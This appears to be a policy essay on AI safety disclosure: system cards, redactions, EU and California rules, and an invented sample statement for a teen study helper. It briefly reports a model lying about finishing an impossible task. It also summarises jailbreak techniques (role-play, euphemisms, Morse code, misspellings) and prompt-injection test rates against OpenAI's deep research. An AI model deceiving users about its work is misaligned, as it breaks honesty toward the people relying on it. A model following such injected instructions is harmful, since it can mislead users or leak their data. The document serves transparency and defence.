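Some details would help attackers more than customers, such as a working jailbreak or the list of terms that a filter blocks. Failure rates rarely do, because knowing that 11% of attacks succeed doesn't help anyone carry one out. A company can usually describe the kind of attack without publishing its text. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), for example, reports that testers got past some refusals with role-playing, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. A product company can use that list to decide what to test for, and it contains no prompt for an attacker to copy.

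The company can delay publishing the details of a fault until it has fixed the fault. It should announce at launch that it is withholding details and give a date for publishing them, because a delay without a date can easily become permanent.

If a company publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them, and a good score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A company can publish the topics, the number of questions and a few examples, and withhold the rest. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers systemic risk, suggests giving test data and code securely to the AI Office so that others can reproduce the results.

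Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a training recipe, and perhaps the exact wording of a product's instructions, but not how often the product failed. A company can keep its tutor's instructions private and still report that they reduced harmful answers from 3% to 1%.

Companies, especially small ones, can fairly object to the cost of a full system card, but most of that cost comes from the testing. A company that has already recorded its model version, the differences from earlier tests, its pass marks and its results can summarize them on half a page in an afternoon. If it can't, it should probably check whether it has finished the testing and recorded the results.

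Companies that test the most may also get the worst headlines. Anthropic published the success rate of attacks on its browser extension, and a critic called the figure, 11.2%, catastrophic. A competitor that published nothing would have given him no number to criticise. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluations for Comet, Perplexity's rival browser agent, although security researchers had found several ways to attack it with prompt injection. Comet's customers had to rely on outsiders to find faults, without a figure like Anthropic's to weigh.

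A company cannot remove this penalty by itself, but it can reduce it by publishing its previous product's result alongside the new one and explaining any flaw in the test. OpenAI did both for deep research, its web research tool. It reported that the tool gave false answers to 13% of a set of questions about people, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, and that the 13% figure was overstated because some of the test's answers were out of date. Rules that require every company to report the same kinds of results would help more, because careful companies would no longer stand out.

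### Showing the results in confidence

A company can also show its full results to someone who will keep them private. Under the EU Code, developers keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safeguards, and give them to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission, these records should also describe how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the developer knows. A regulator could therefore learn things about a consumer product that a public summary leaves out.

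Records help a regulator only if it has enough people to read them. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

Independent testers can publish a conclusion while keeping the details private, which regulators often won't do. Apollo Research's figure for how often GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible task is useful even to readers who never see the transcripts. But testers need permission to publish bad results, and the company should not be able to edit them.

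Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure, which it argues can't create public trust by itself. That seems right for consumer products. A regulator may learn from a confidential report that an AI companion works poorly in long conversations, but a parent who never hears about the problem won't know to set a time limit.

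### Deep research and its late system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI's second AI agent has been officially released*. The tool spends up to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. They had had access for 23 days when OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day it began giving access to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month (Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*).

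Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further for browsing, before OpenAI released o3 itself. It is therefore not an example of a released model in a new product, and OpenAI could not have argued that people already had the model. The case is still useful for deciding when to publish, because OpenAI had paying customers before it had a public report.

OpenAI wrote in the card that it carried out "rigorous safety testing", evaluations under its Preparedness Framework and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It said it also tested the new risks of browsing and added safeguards against them. The company reported that it found ways to improve its methods during this work, so it did more human and automated testing for some risks before it widened access.

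Critics objected more to the lack of disclosure than to the testing. *We're in Deep Research*, an essay published after the Pro launch, accepts that OpenAI tested the model and took it through its internal committees. It quotes OpenAI's promise to publish a card "when we widen access to Plus users". From that promise and what its author had confirmed, the essay concludes that OpenAI thought disclosure was required for a release to Plus users, free users or API customers, but not for a release to Pro users alone.

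The petition *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card* asked whether OpenAI was assuming that Pro users posed no risk. It attracted 15 supporters. Its page declares victory, but OpenAI had already promised the card, so the petition probably made no difference.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not publishing a final system card on 2 February, since it was still improving its tests. But Pro subscribers needed the information as much as anyone, because a hostile web page can mislead a tool whether its user pays $20 or $200.

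The card contained information they could have used. OpenAI tried to make deep research follow instructions hidden in the material it read, and reported the results before and after its safeguards. Adding up its separate tests gives these totals:

| Attacks on deep research | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 succeeded (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| Multimodal | 18 of 161 succeeded (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

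Before the safeguards, the multimodal attacks succeeded nearly four times as often, which is a useful warning for any company whose product will read images from the web. Because OpenAI published the number of trials, readers can see how uncertain the results are. One success in 181 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 2.6%. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests.

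The card also describes two dangers from prompt injection, wrong answers and the theft of a user's private data. OpenAI made theft harder by stopping deep research from building its own web addresses, but all the attack rates in the card's prompt-injection tables are for changed answers. A company planning to connect a similar tool to customers' files would know from the card that it had to test for theft itself.

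These tables have no dates, so outsiders can't tell which results OpenAI had when it launched to Pro users. OpenAI could have published a one-page statement on 2 February listing the tests it had finished and those still under way, then replaced it with the full card three weeks later.

A sensible rule is to publish something by the day the first ordinary customers get access, even if the company calls the release a preview and charges $200 a month for it. The exception is a short trial in which everyone has agreed to test the product and has received the known risks in writing.

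### Choosing a format

A new model, or a product with powerful new abilities, usually deserves a full system card. One card can cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, Terra and Luna, and treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A shared card avoids repetition, but readers have to check which model produced each result, particularly since OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each one.

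An addendum works well for a smaller change, as long as readers can tell which earlier results still apply. A model's name doesn't reliably show how much has changed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model with a different name and version number, while ChatGPT Images 2.6 has its own card. A product company should also read the original card before relying on an addendum.

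OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub is a third format, a running page of scores on standard tests. It makes models easy to compare, and a developer can update it without writing a new report. But the scores don't show why someone approved a launch. When the developer updates the page, it should keep the old scores so readers can see what people knew at the time.

For a plain chat app built on a well-tested model, a short statement that the app relies on the model's existing safety testing may be enough. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4.1 came close to such a statement, but posts on a social network are easy to lose.

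| Format | When to use it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full system card | New model, or major new abilities | Whether the tested version is the released one |
| Addendum | New feature or a modest update | Which earlier results it replaces |
| Running scores page | Regular comparison of several models | Version, date, and whether old scores are still available |
| Statement of reliance | Familiar model with few changes around it | Whether it lists the differences and explains why they don't matter |

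Most product companies should start with a statement of reliance and add the results of their own tests. They can't write most of a system card because they didn't train the model, but they can describe their own product better than the model's developer can.

### What the rules let companies remove

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of its testing, the capability results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. If a model is above High, OpenAI will also publish information about its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

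The section doesn't define a major deployment or set a deadline. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to marking what it removed, so a reader could mistake a shortened report for a complete one. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. This option might have helped the safety staff who didn't know about the ChatGPT launch.

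The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is stricter about redactions. A developer may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A system card counts as the required transparency report if it contains the same information.

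The law is also stricter about timing. The report is due by the time the developer deploys the model, and "deploy" includes making it available to a third party for use. The only exception is access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law makes no distinction between a $20 plan and a $200 plan. If a developer launched something like deep research today, with a model large enough for SB 53 to cover, publishing the report 23 days after the first paying customers got access would probably break the law.

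The report can still lack detail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer's risk summary must cover the results and the role of outside evaluators, but lawmakers removed the testing disclosure requirements in earlier proposals. A developer could satisfy the law without publishing its test questions or the number of trials. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

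The EU approach gives regulators more information and the public less than California's SB 53 does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a law firm's summary, contrasts SB 53's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. Under the Code, signatories also publish a summary of a Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

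A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This saves effort, but outsiders may hear nothing when a developer relies on an earlier assessment. The developer has to make the comparison anyway, so publishing a paragraph about it would take very little extra work.

None of these rules requires a product company to publish how its chatbot treats teenagers, so companies that want customers to know will mostly have to publish this information voluntarily.

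### How much companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents available at the end of 2025 and looked for eight kinds of safety information on each. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Developers published capability results for nine agents, often without matching safety results.

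Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the total seems to depend on which documents qualify.) HubSpot, which makes business software, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its agents but did not publish the method or the results, so its customers could not tell whether the agents did well.

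Companies that relied on earlier tests probably appear in the survey to have disclosed nothing, because the researchers counted only information about the agent, not about the model inside it. Nearly all the agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, many of which have system cards. Some companies may have read those cards carefully and decided they were sufficient, but the researchers couldn't count that decision unless the company published it.

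In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about training data, computing power, risks, use and other matters. The average was 40.69 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

That fall is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its questions, raised the standard for several of them, and scored four companies for the first time. But other signs also suggest that transparency declined. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

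Four developers that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest, possibly because business customers can ask for documents before signing a contract, while someone downloading a free app can't. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top.

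More recent work suggests the gap continues after launch. Partnership on AI examined whether 13 organisations published information about use, incidents and effects on society. Its review drew on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), and found uneven progress. A company's launch statement should therefore include a date for its first update, or customers may never find out whether the tests predicted what happened.

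### A sample statement

The study helper for 13- to 17-year-olds could have a statement like the one below. The company (Larkfield), its model and all the results are invented.

Larkfield reports a test that the helper failed at first. If it reported only the final result, a later product team might remove the limit on conversation length to please students, not realising that the limit was a safeguard.

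| Larkfield Study Helper | Safety statement, published on launch day, 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Version | Study Helper 1.0 runs Corvid 3, version of 14 October 2026, with Larkfield's tutor instructions (version 22) and crisis-message filter. |
| Earlier report | Larkfield relies on the developer's October system card for weapons and hacking only. The developer confirmed in writing that it tested this version. |
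| Differences | The developer tested adults' typed questions. Study Helper adds teenage users, tutor instructions, photographs, web search and memory. |
| New tests | Larkfield set its limits first, then tested the finished app with all filters on. In the first round, 19 of 400 long conversations contained a serious failure, which was over the limit. Larkfield capped conversations at 60 messages and repeated every test. |
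| Final results | The crisis message failed to appear in 1 of 4,740 scripted conversations (limit: 1). Serious failures occurred in 3 of 400 long conversations (limit: 3). Hidden instructions changed 4 of 500 answers (limit: 5) and exposed no student data. The helper refused 31 of 1,000 ordinary homework questions (limit: 50). |
| Gaps | Adults wrote all the scripts, in English. Larkfield has not tested use over more than one week. Its school pilot had too few conversations about self-harm to measure rare failures. |
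| Withheld | Larkfield is keeping its scripts private so that future models don't train on them, and its filter terms so that users can't avoid them. It will describe the four successful attacks by 28 February, after fixing the faults. Two independent testers have the full results and may publish their conclusions. |
| Decision | Larkfield's head of child protection approved the launch on 8 January. Larkfield will publish its first update on 12 April. |
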